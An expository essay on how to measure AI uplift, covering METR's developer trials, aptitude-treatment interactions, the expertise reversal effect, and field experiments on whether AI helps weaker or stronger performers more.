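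The researchers assigned each task to a condition by coin flip, so the same developers worked under both conditions. If they had put eight developers in each arm, the average skill of the arms would typically have differed by half a standard deviation.

This design leaves the difficulty of the tasks as a large source of noise, and the forecasts helped to deal with that. The analysis used the model

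log T = α + β × AI + γ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β gives the AI's effect. A value of 0.17 means that tasks took about 19% longer.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted larger savings, with economists averaging 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

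Without the adjustment, the slowdown would have looked much larger, since tasks took 34% longer on average with AI in the raw data. Becker and colleagues explain that, by chance, random assignment allowed AI on slightly harder tasks, judging by the forecasts. This imbalance distorted the raw estimate even though it wasn't statistically significant.

The developers were badly wrong about whether AI would speed them up, but they had a good idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. If that correlation held on the logarithmic scale of the analysis, adjusting for the forecasts would cut the variance by about a third.

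Becker and colleagues mostly left out a separate term for each developer because it explained little once the forecasts were in the model, as one would expect if slower developers also forecast longer times. They found a similar slowdown when they included the terms.

Becker and colleagues recruited only sixteen developers. They calculated the reported interval by treating the tasks as the sample, which is reasonable for estimating the effect on these developers. The interval became somewhat wider when they also allowed for chance in which developers they had recruited.

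### When developers refused to work without AI

After the first trial, one developer told the researchers that they would probably not take part again because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Reluctance to work without AI became the main problem in the next trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this larger study, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones and collected more than 800 tasks.

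METR's (2026) raw results point towards a speed-up. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The interval for new developers is narrower than the one from 2025, so the larger trial did improve statistical precision. However, METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping developers.

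Programmers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to give it up for half of their tasks, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. The trial's sample therefore lacked many of the most active AI users.

The developers chose which tasks to submit, which also changed what the trial measured. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

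Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, even a perfect experiment on the other seven will show a saving of 5%. Randomisation balances only the tasks included in the trial, and a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 5%, not of the 21.5%.

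Another problem arose after random assignment, when some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. One finished none of those tasks. This is more serious in principle, because the completed tasks in the two conditions are no longer comparable. In the 2025 trial, only seven tasks without AI and six with it had gone unfinished. Some developers in the later trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

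METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Both seem plausible given which tasks and people were missing from the trial, but it can't show how large the benefit was. The time saved on a task may also differ from the value gained, since some developers said that AI had changed the kinds of task they took on. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately.

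The alternatives that METR considered tend to be less precise than the original design. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would give even more developers a reason to refuse to take part. It would also have less statistical power, because differences in skill between developers would again affect the comparison. Giving everyone the same fixed task would prevent selective submission but make the study less realistic. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to agree to work without AI.

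METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked with AI and nobody chose the task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, and the researchers randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot measured the difference between two models, not the effect of access to AI. It also compared different people, so a good pretest would again be valuable.

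### Where the remedies fall short

In a within-person design, the first task usually changes how a person does the second, if only through practice, although the design assumes it doesn't. Suppose AI adds 8 points to a person's score and practice adds 4 points on the second task. The apparent gain from AI will be 4 points for people who use it first and 12 for people who use it second. If half of the participants follow each order, the average is the correct 8.

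This balancing fails when what people learn depends on whether they had AI. If those who use AI first also learn something from it that adds 6 points to their score on the later task, their apparent gain falls from 4 to −2, and the average falls to 5. The trial then understates the AI's effect because participants keep what the AI taught them. This may matter little for routine programming, but it matters a great deal in a study of whether AI can teach novices a laboratory technique. The most efficient design is therefore hardest to use in some of the trials where participants are most expensive.

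Becker and colleagues point out that developers may get worse at working without AI as they come to rely on it over time. A measured speed-up could then arise partly because they have become slower without it.

Spillover into the control group, through sharing or secret AI use, can shrink the estimated effect. If a fifth of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, a true effect of 0.5 SD is estimated as 0.4 SD, and the trial needs 99 people per arm instead of 63. Researchers can assign whole teams to one condition to keep sharing within an arm, but the design effect then increases the sample they need. Screen recordings can at least show how common cheating is. In the 2025 METR trial, developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings checked for tasks where it was forbidden.

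A pretest taken without AI measures domain skill, so it should predict scores in the control arm well. Scores in the AI arm also depend on AI-use skill, which the pretest doesn't measure. If the pretest correlates with final scores at 0.7 in the control arm but only 0.3 in the AI arm, the trial needs about 45 people per arm, compared with 32 if the correlation were 0.7 in both.

Researchers can also measure skill at using AI beforehand, but experience may be a poor proxy for it. In the 2025 METR trial, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The one developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. Then a second developer, who had been slower with AI, corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. Including their tasks cut the estimated speed-up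 for developers with more than 50 hours from about 25% to roughly zero. A pretest with AI would measure the skill more directly, but it would also give the control arm practice with the tool.

Even a within-person comparison doesn't remove the effect of differences in skill at using AI, because that skill affects only the score with AI. Two people with the same domain skill can therefore gain very different amounts from using AI.

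## The view that the interaction between person and aid is the finding

If two people gain very different amounts from the same AI system, a researcher can make that difference the subject of the trial. Educational psychologists have studied teaching methods this way since the 1950s and have reported many aptitude-treatment interactions, but few have replicated.

### Cronbach's two disciplines

The programme goes back to *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1957), a presidential address to the American Psychological Association that described a profession split between experimental and correlational psychologists. Experimental psychologists changed people's conditions and compared the averages. They treated differences between people as "error variance" and tried to get rid of them, for instance by recruiting from a narrow group. Correlational psychologists, who developed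 aptitude tests, studied those differences. But they wanted everyone to receive the same treatment, so they counted variation in treatment as error.

Uplift researchers divide in a similar way. Those who try to remove the effect of skill through trial design think like Cronbach's experimenters, and those who say the team matters more than the AI think like his testers. Cronbach complained that neither group studied how a treatment's effect depends on the person who receives it.

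The complaint was partly practical, because someone choosing between two treatments needs to know who will do better with which. A good predictor of success may not help with that. Cronbach's example was a general intelligence test used to sort pupils into college preparatory and other courses. Because the test predicts success in every subject, it is a poor guide to which course suits a particular pupil. Similarly, a pretest in an uplift study might predict final scores well, and so make the trial more precise, without predicting who gains from AI.

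Cronbach also described an experiment in Vienna in which some children watched a film and others read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text. If the two groups also had the same spread of scores, a child one SD above average on the mental test would understand about 0.47 SD more from the film than from the text, and a child one SD below average about 0.47 SD less, but a comparison of averages would miss both effects.

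### When the lines cross

An interaction between person and aid can be shown on a graph of task score against unaided skill, with one line for people who have the aid and another for people who don't. If the aid adds the same amount to everyone's score, the lines are parallel and there is no interaction. In an ordinal interaction, the lines have different slopes but don't cross, so the same condition is better for everyone. In a disordinal interaction, the lines cross, so which condition is better depends on a person's unaided skill.

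An invented aid can produce either pattern:

| | Score without the aid | Score with the aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Trained | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Expert | 90 | 85 | −5 |

A trial of novices and trained people would find an ordinal interaction, in which both groups do better with the aid and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15. With novices and experts, the interaction would be disordinal, because the aid helps novices but makes experts do worse. If the two groups are the same size, giving everyone the aid raises the average score from 65 to 72.5, but giving it only to the novices raises it to 75.

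In these figures the effect of the aid is 40 minus half the unaided score, so the lines cross at a score of 80. A trial of novices and trained people includes nobody that good. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, warn that an interaction can look ordinal, meaning the lines don't cross, because the sample stops short of the crossing point. They also warn against trusting a straight line through two points, because many curves would fit those points equally well. A trial without experts therefore can't show whether the aid would lower experts' scores.

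Early researchers tended to count only crossing lines as interactions. Snow (1976) admits in *Research on Aptitudes* to having done this, and argues that whether the lines cross matters less than it seems, partly because treatments have costs. If giving one person the invented aid cost as much as 10 points were worth, only the novices should get it, whether or not the lines crossed.

Smith and Sechrest point out that showing either kind of interaction requires at least four averages. Researchers must show that AI helps novices and experts by different amounts, and comparing the two groups' p-values doesn't do this. Suppose novices gain 10 points and experts gain 5, each with a standard error of 4. The novices' gain is statistically significant and the experts' isn't, but the difference between the gains is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is weak evidence of any interaction.

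### The search for interactions

Cronbach and Snow spent years reviewing studies of instruction for interactions of this kind, and published the results as a book in 1977. They defined aptitude broadly, as any personal characteristic that predicts success under a particular treatment, so anxiety could count as well as intelligence. Shortly before the book came out, Snow reported its conclusions that interactions clearly existed and some could be replicated, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

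Some of the best examples involved personality. In a 1971 experiment by Domino, one instructor taught four sections of an introductory psychology course, two in a style that emphasised conformity and two in one that emphasised independence. Domino took students with extreme scores on a personality test and divided them randomly between the styles. Independent students did better with the style that emphasised independence, and conforming students did better with the other. Other researchers found that anxious students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, while calmer students learned more when they took part. Domino replicated that result in an English course.

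Peterson (1976) varied structure and participation separately in a two-week social studies unit. According to Snow, the results roughly matched Domino's but complicated the finding about anxiety and showed that Cronbach and Snow's general account of motivation was too simple. Peterson's study was fragile because it had only one class for each of its four conditions.

By 1975 Cronbach had become much less hopeful, as Flis (2018) describes in a thesis on the history of psychology. If the effect of a teaching method depends on students' anxiety, the influence of anxiety may depend on their ability, and the influence of ability may depend on the subject or the school. Researchers can always suspect a further interaction that they haven't tested. In Cronbach's words, "generalizations decay", because conditions also change over time.

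Each yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups to compare, so five characteristics make 32 groups and ten make 1,024. If Hong and colleagues had divided their 153 novices by five such characteristics, each group would have had about five people, split between two arms.

### What counts as evidence

Researchers later tested the idea that weaker students need structured teaching while stronger students do better with freedom, and got conflicting results. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on fractions that supported the idea. On the harder problems, stronger pupils did better after working through examples at their own pace, and weaker pupils did better after a teacher-led lesson. But another study of fractions, with 117 pupils, found no interaction between ability and teaching method.

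A third experiment, on social studies, found the reverse on multiple-choice questions. Stronger students did best with lectures and weaker students with less structured methods. The researchers suggested that lectures place heavy demands on attention and memory, which stronger students can meet. That may be right, but adding this explanation after seeing the results makes the original idea harder to refute. Either result seems to fit if lectures count as structured when weaker students do well with them and as demanding when those students do badly.

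Pashler and colleagues mainly challenged the popular belief that people have learning styles and that teachers should match them, for example by giving "visual learners" pictures. They argued that to support this belief, researchers must sort learners by style, randomly assign those within each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results must show that the best method for one style is not the best for another.

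Although the literature on learning styles is enormous, the reviewers found only one study that might meet this standard. It began with 324 gifted students and used 112 of them for the relevant comparison. The reported benefit of matching appeared only in heavily processed scores, after the researchers removed outliers for reasons they didn't specify. Massa and Mayer (2006) ran three experiments with an electronics lesson, tried nearly 20 ways of telling visual from verbal learners, and found no evidence that matching helped with any of them.

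Each additional measure is another chance for a false positive. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated characteristics, none of which has any influence, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" interaction at the usual threshold. Researchers who choose their moderators after seeing the data can therefore nearly always find something to report.

An uplift study can meet most of these requirements by measuring skill before the trial, randomising within skill groups and scoring everyone on the same task. It doesn't need to show that the lines cross. Pashler and colleagues required that because they were asking whether teachers should treat people differently, which makes little sense if one method is best for all. An uplift study measures how much different people gain, so an ordinal interaction is enough.

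Psychotherapy researchers also hoped that matching patients to therapies would reveal larger benefits than the disappointing averages. Smith and Sechrest concluded that interactions between patient and therapy might be "infrequent, undependable, and difficult to detect", and predicted that better studies would more often uncover average effects that earlier work had missed. The clearest interactions they could name were obvious. For example, exposure to the feared object helps people with phobias but wouldn't help people with depression.

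This record is a reason to doubt any single report that AI helps one type of person more than another. But many of the failed searches used small samples or vague measures, so the record doesn't justify assuming that everyone gains equally. Pashler and colleagues saw more consistent results when researchers measured a specific mental ability and designed a teaching method to support it. Prior knowledge of the subject is also much more specific than general ability or learning style.

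### Guidance that stops helping

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews teaching techniques that work very well with beginners but lose their value, or even do harm, as learners gain experience. Slava Kalyuga, who co-wrote that review, attributes this to the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently thinking about, and explains it in detail in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007).

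A beginner sees an electrical wiring diagram as a collection of separate parts, and each unfamiliar part takes up working memory. Without guidance, the beginner has to guess how the parts work together and test each guess, which leaves little capacity for learning. A written explanation beside each part makes the guessing unnecessary.

An experienced person has stored the common arrangements in long-term memory and can treat each as a single unit. The explanation repeats what they know, but they still read it and compare it with their own knowledge. This takes up working memory they could have used for whatever is new in the diagram.

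In 1998, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller had trainees study wiring diagrams either alone or with explanations built in. Among beginners, the explanations raised scores by 1.67 SD on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 SD on a test of fault-finding. After intensive training, learners with the explanations scored 0.44 and 0.88 SD lower on the same tests than those with the diagram alone, and found the material harder to learn from.

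Both comparisons were small, with 17 beginners in the first and 30 trained learners in the later one. On the operation and troubleshooting test, the rough 95% interval for the effect of the explanations was 0.6 to 2.8 SD for beginners and −1.2 to 0.3 SD for trained learners. The explanations clearly lost most of their value for trained learners on this test, but they may not have become harmful. The evidence of harm is stronger for fault-finding, where the interval for trained learners was about −1.6 to −0.1 SD.

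An aid doesn't always become a hindrance as people gain skill. In a later experiment from the same group, learners wrote programs for relay circuits after either studying worked examples or solving problems. The advantage of worked examples fell from 0.90 SD to 0.23 SD with training but stayed positive. In a study of a chemistry simulation, added pictures hindered students with more knowledge when the material covered two properties of a gas at a time. When it covered three at once, the pictures helped everyone, presumably because even the stronger students found the material difficult.

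A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues gives the best overall estimate. It combined 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Learners with low prior knowledge did 0.505 SD better with more support, and learners with high prior knowledge did 0.428 SD worse. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools.

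If a trial recruited equal numbers of each kind of learner, the average effect of support would be about 0.04 SD. Detecting that average would take about 10,000 people per arm by the earlier rule of thumb, even though the effect on each kind of learner is ten times larger.

Two things limit how far these results apply to uplift studies. First, "expert" often means something modest in this research, such as a trainee after several weeks of practice. Kalyuga uses the word for fluency in a narrow class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Second, the cause of the pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. Tetzlaff and colleagues discuss motivation as well as working memory as possible causes, since close guidance may make a beginner feel competent and an experienced learner feel controlled.

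### An aid that adapts and can do the work

Cronbach, Snow and Kalyuga wrote about lessons and training materials, so applying their work to AI assistants is an extrapolation. The simplest prediction is that an assistant works like detailed guidance. Novices should then gain a lot, while experts should gain little or do worse, because they have to read and check explanations they don't need.

METR's 2025 finding that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI fits this prediction but doesn't test it. The trial had no beginners for comparison, and unreliable AI output, rather than redundant explanations, could have slowed the developers.

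Unlike a textbook, an AI assistant lets an expert ask for one missing fact and skip the rest. Kalyuga expects redundant information to interfere most when knowledgeable learners can't avoid it. An assistant that answers briefly when asked should therefore do experts less harm than one that explains every step.

But this flexibility leaves users to plan their own lessons and exercises, and a novice may not know what to ask. If stronger students do cope better with unstructured teaching, a chatbot could help them most, the opposite of what the expertise reversal effect suggests. The outcome may depend on the product as much as the model. An assistant that finds out what the user knows and sets out the next step could help novices more, while a plain chat window running the same model could help experts more. Some AI trials have found larger gains for novices, and others for experts.

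Participants in an AI trial shape the treatment through the questions they ask, whereas in a classroom experiment researchers decide what each group receives. If experts gain more, they may have made better use of the same answers, or their questions may have produced better answers. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding an arm in which everyone receives the same AI answers, written in advance.

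The analogy is weakest when the AI can do the task itself. Experiments on expertise reversal measure what people learn from the material, but an uplift study usually measures what they produce with access to the AI. Cronbach's remarks on engineering psychologists, who tried to simplify jobs until anyone could do them, fit this case better. If a display is large enough for a short-sighted worker to read, an eye test no longer predicts who will do the job well.

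Suppose an AI system working alone would score 70 on a task, a novice 40 and an expert 90. If both people hand in the AI's answer unchanged, the novice gains 30 points and the expert loses 20. If the expert recognises that their own answer is better and submits that, they lose nothing. Whether the AI helps the novice but hurts the expert therefore depends on how well the expert judges the AI's work, which is part of AI-use skill.

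If the AI would score 95 alone, a novice who would score 40 without it gains 55 points by copying its answer, and an expert who would score 90 gains 5. The novice gains more because they started lower, not because of working memory. But if the AI's answer contains an error that makes it useless until someone fixes it, perhaps only the expert gains. The same two people could show any of these patterns, depending on what the AI can do alone.

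An interaction measured with one model may not hold for the next. Cronbach worried that findings about people and teaching methods would go out of date as conditions changed. With AI, the treatment also changes, often within months, so researchers may need to measure the interaction again even when the participants and the task stay the same.

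## Evidence that AI helps weaker performers most

In most large early trials of AI assistants, people who were worse at a task gained more from AI. One would expect this if the finished work mixes the person's own work with the model's.

### How blending narrows a gap

Suppose that, working alone, two people would score 40 and 80 on a task and a model would score 70. If each person's finished work is half their own and half the model's, they score 55 and 75. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 20, and the stronger person loses 5 points.

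If the model's share of the work is *w*, the general rule is:

score with AI = (1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × model's score

If a person's score with AI is a weighted average of the model's score (weight *w*) and their own (weight 1 − *w*), they gain *w* × (model's score − own score). People far below the model gain the most, and anyone above it loses. The model contributes the same amount to everyone's score, so the gap between two people's scores shrinks to 1 − *w* of its original size.

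How much the gap narrows therefore depends on the model's share of the work and not on how good the model is. With equal weights:

| Model's own score | Weaker person (40 alone) | Stronger person (80 alone) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 70 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| 95 | 67.5 | 87.5 | 20 |

The worst of these models halves the gap between the two people's work even though it makes both people's work worse, so a narrower gap doesn't show that AI helped anyone.

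Real users can depart from this rule. Experts may ignore a model that is worse than they are, and the model's contribution also varies from person to person because people ask it different things. Suppose people's own scores have an SD of 10, and the quality of what they get from the model also has an SD of 10, unrelated to their skill. If the finished score weights the two equally, its SD is √(5² + 5²), or about 7. If everyone submits the model's answer unchanged, the SD is 10 again, even though domain skill no longer affects scores. AI can therefore remove the gap between strong and weak performers without making scores more alike.

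### Support agents, writers and consultants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. Starting in late 2020, their employer gave some of them a tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool suggested replies the agents could use, edit or ignore.

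Managers decided who got the tool and when, so the rollout wasn't random. The researchers compared the change in each agent's performance after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. The company had first run a small randomised pilot, but the researchers had no data on which agents were in its control group.

With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured each agent's skill before they got access, using an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month also gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Low skill and inexperience each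 predicted a larger gain after controlling for the other.

The blending rule fits these results well. The developer trained the tool on the company's chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Its suggestions may have been about as good as the best agents' own replies, which would explain why those agents had little to gain. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the rate was similar at all skill levels.

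Researchers saw this pattern early on in writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and randomly gave half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality. People who had performed worse at baseline gained more.

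*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4, as it was in spring 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. All of them first did a pretest without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 exercises on inventing and marketing a new shoe. Graders rated their answers on a 10-point scale, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that consultants who scored in the bottom half on the pretest improved by 31%, while those in the top half improved by 11%.

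These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They compare AI users' scores on the shoe exercises with their own pretest scores on a different task, planning a new drink, rather than with a control group's scores. People who had an unlucky pretest would probably have improved anyway, which exaggerates the difference between the halves.

AI also didn't make the consultants' scores more alike. The standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. If weaker consultants did catch up, something else must have increased the spread, most likely differences in how people used the model.

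Skill did not swamp AI in this experiment. The arm a consultant was in accounted for 61% of the variance in quality, whereas AI access accounted for less than 2% in the RAND study. Part of the reason is that the firm accepts only about 1% of applicants, so its consultants are unusually similar. Each consultant's score was also an average over many exercises with three graders each, which cancels out much of the luck. In a separate check, design students rated the creativity of each shoe idea individually. AI still raised the average rating by 12% to 14%, but it accounted for only 1.5% of the variance across about 15,400 ratings. Even with the same people and the same AI, the share of variance due to AI depends heavily on how much researchers average the scores before calculating it.

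The remaining consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in a set of interview notes. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and training.

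The model was worse than the consultants at this task, so combining its output with their own judgment lowered their performance. The training may have made this worse by leading consultants to rely on GPT-4 more, though the difference between the two AI arms wasn't significant at the usual threshold. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong.

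Dell'Acqua and colleagues also mention an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which the weakest students improved enormously on law school exams when they used AI, while the strongest did worse. The model may have been better than some of the students and worse than others.

### The gap between more and less educated people

Workers in a single occupation have already passed the same hiring process, so studying them misses much of the variation in skill among people in general. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, in late 2025. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if any. The other 654 had completed more than half of one.

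Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to work out the cause from a short report with a chart and a table, then write a reply that proposed a solution. People in the AI arm could use an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. An AI model graded the replies, with two thirds of the score for content and one third for writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the AI model's was above 0.9.

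After submitting the reply, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives average scores relative to the less educated control group, whose average is set to zero, in units of that group's standard deviation.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task without AI | 0.000 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Main task with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, people who had worked without AI | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
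| Follow-up, people who had worked with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

On the main task, AI raised scores by 1.242 SD among less educated participants and by 0.834 SD among more educated ones. The difference of 0.408 SD is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. AI closed about three quarters of the gap between the two groups, and less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The share who identified the cause of the problem rose from 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated group. These figures probably understate the effect of AI, because about 13% of the control group seem to have used AI secretly.

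Under the blending rule, closing three quarters of the gap means that the model supplied three quarters of the work. The model's own score would have to be about 1.7 SD, well above the average of either group, which explains why both groups gained. The chat logs show that users relied heavily on the assistant. Among people who used it, 64% pasted its text into their reply in full and another 34% used part of it.

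But the researchers inferred skill from education, and people with the same education differ a lot in skill. The published standard errors imply that scores within each education group had an SD of about 1, with or without AI. If three quarters of every reply had been the same AI answer, that SD would have fallen to about 0.25, so people evidently got very different amounts of help. One in six people in the AI arm never used the assistant during the task, and those who asked it about more parts of the problem scored far higher.

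By a rough estimate from the published figures, AI access accounts for about 18% of the variance in scores on the main task and education for about 2%. Nearly 80% is variation among people with the same level of education and the same access. AI access therefore mattered much more than education, but the trial can't show whether it mattered more than skill, because much of that 80% could come from differences in skill that education level doesn't measure.

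### Better work without better skills

The follow-up questions help separate what people produced with AI from what they could do afterwards without it. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher on the follow-up than those who hadn't, compared with a gain of 1.242 SD on the main task. The education gap was 0.200 SD among people who had used AI and 0.300 SD among those who hadn't. The difference between these gaps is smaller than its standard error, so AI may not have narrowed the gap in unaided performance.

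AI had therefore made the two groups' work similar, but not their abilities. If the groups lost access to AI, most of the original difference would probably return. However, the follow-up is a limited test of ability because it came straight after the task and covered the same problem. It measured what people had understood and remembered, and a new problem might have given a different result.

Participants who worked longer tended to learn more. Among those who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, the slower half and the faster half both scored between 1.8 and 2.0 SD on the main task. On the follow-up, the slower group scored 0.73 SD and the faster group 0.07 SD. The extra time may have helped people learn from the AI's answer. But participants chose how long to spend, so the slower group may simply have been more conscientious or more interested in the problem.

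People may learn more from AI over several months than in a 20-minute session. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the support agents' tool to see how agents worked without it. Agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the benefit was larger the longer they had used it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. Still, the results suggest that some of the weaker agents' gains were gains in skill.

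### Specialists working alone and in pairs

Teams can fill gaps in their members' knowledge without AI, so an AI system might add less to a team than to a person working alone. Dell'Acqua and another group of researchers tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024 and reported the results in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. In the experiment, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas to meet real needs in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

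Experts who didn't know which condition each proposal came from rated the 550 resulting proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD higher, individuals with AI 0.37 SD higher and pairs with AI 0.39 SD higher. Using AI thus helped about as much as working with a colleague with different expertise. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it, but chance could explain that difference. The AI groups had also received an hour of training in using the tool for such work, which may account for part of their advantage.

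The Procter & Gamble results are relevant to RAND's conclusion about team composition. Adding a second specialist and adding AI had effects of similar size, and both were small compared with the ordinary variation between proposals. The four conditions together accounted for only about 2% of the variance in quality. With 550 proposals, the researchers could still detect AI's benefit to individuals.

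AI also changed the kinds of ideas specialists proposed. Among people working alone, R&D staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards marketing, but this difference disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI tended to write either clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, perhaps because one member dominated, while pairs with AI produced a more even mix. Blending can also explain this, because if the model's suggestions are balanced, mixing them with a specialist's own ideas moves both kinds of specialist towards the middle.

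But the less experienced staff did not gain more in quality. The researchers inferred familiarity with the task by asking whether product development was a core part of people's jobs. Among people working alone, AI raised quality by 0.32 SD for those less familiar with the task and by 0.43 SD for those more familiar. The difference between these gains is well within what chance could produce. The two groups had also scored almost the same without AI, so there was little gap for AI to close.

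### Whether the pattern holds with newer models

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment with customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives some support to the earlier findings. AI shortened the workers' chats and raised customer ratings, but it also showed signs of disrupting how top performers worked. This resembles the slight decline in quality among the best agents who used the GPT-3 tool.

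The education experiment used GPT-4.1, which is newer than the models in the customer-support and consulting studies but far behind the best models of late 2026. METR's pilot used a recent model, Fable 5, but every participant had AI, so the pilot can't show whether access narrows the gap between weak and strong performers.

The blending rule suggests that if people leave the same share of the work to a better model, everyone's score rises by the same amount and the gap between weaker and stronger performers doesn't change. In practice, people would probably leave more of the work to a better model, which would shrink the gap further. Once a model outperforms even experts at a task, domain skill would matter only if it helps people ask for the right thing or catch a mistake.

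People may also use better models to attempt harder tasks, which again require an expert's help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* warns that more capable models could weaken or reverse the pattern it found, and cites a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality does not necessarily move in one direction as AI improves. In some trials, the strongest performers have already gained the most.

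## Evidence that AI helps stronger performers most, and that using AI is a skill of its own

AI can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers when its answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and stronger performers are much better at noticing the wrong ones.

### How catching errors widens a gap

Suppose one person answers 60% of a set of questions correctly when working alone, and another answers 75%. A model answers 70% correctly, and both people now start from its answers. The weaker person fixes 10% of the model's errors, and the stronger person fixes 80%. The model makes 30 errors in every 100 questions, so the weaker person fixes 3 and scores 73%, while the stronger person fixes 24 and scores 94%. Both do better than they did alone, but the gap between them grows from 15 percentage points to 21.

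If the model is right a share *p* of the time and the user fixes a share *c* of its errors, the rule is:

score with AI = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

This assumes that both people get equally good answers from the model, use it for every question and never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the weaker person also changed a tenth of the model's right answers to wrong ones, they would lose 7 points and score 66.

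The gap between two users is (1 − *p*) times the difference between their catch rates, so it depends on how often the model is wrong. With the same two people:

| Model's accuracy | Weaker person (60 alone) | Stronger person (75 alone) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 90 | 35 |
| 70% | 73 | 94 | 21 |
| 90% | 91 | 98 | 7 |

The least accurate model makes the weaker person perform worse than they do alone but still helps the stronger person. Models with an accuracy above about 79% narrow the gap between the two.

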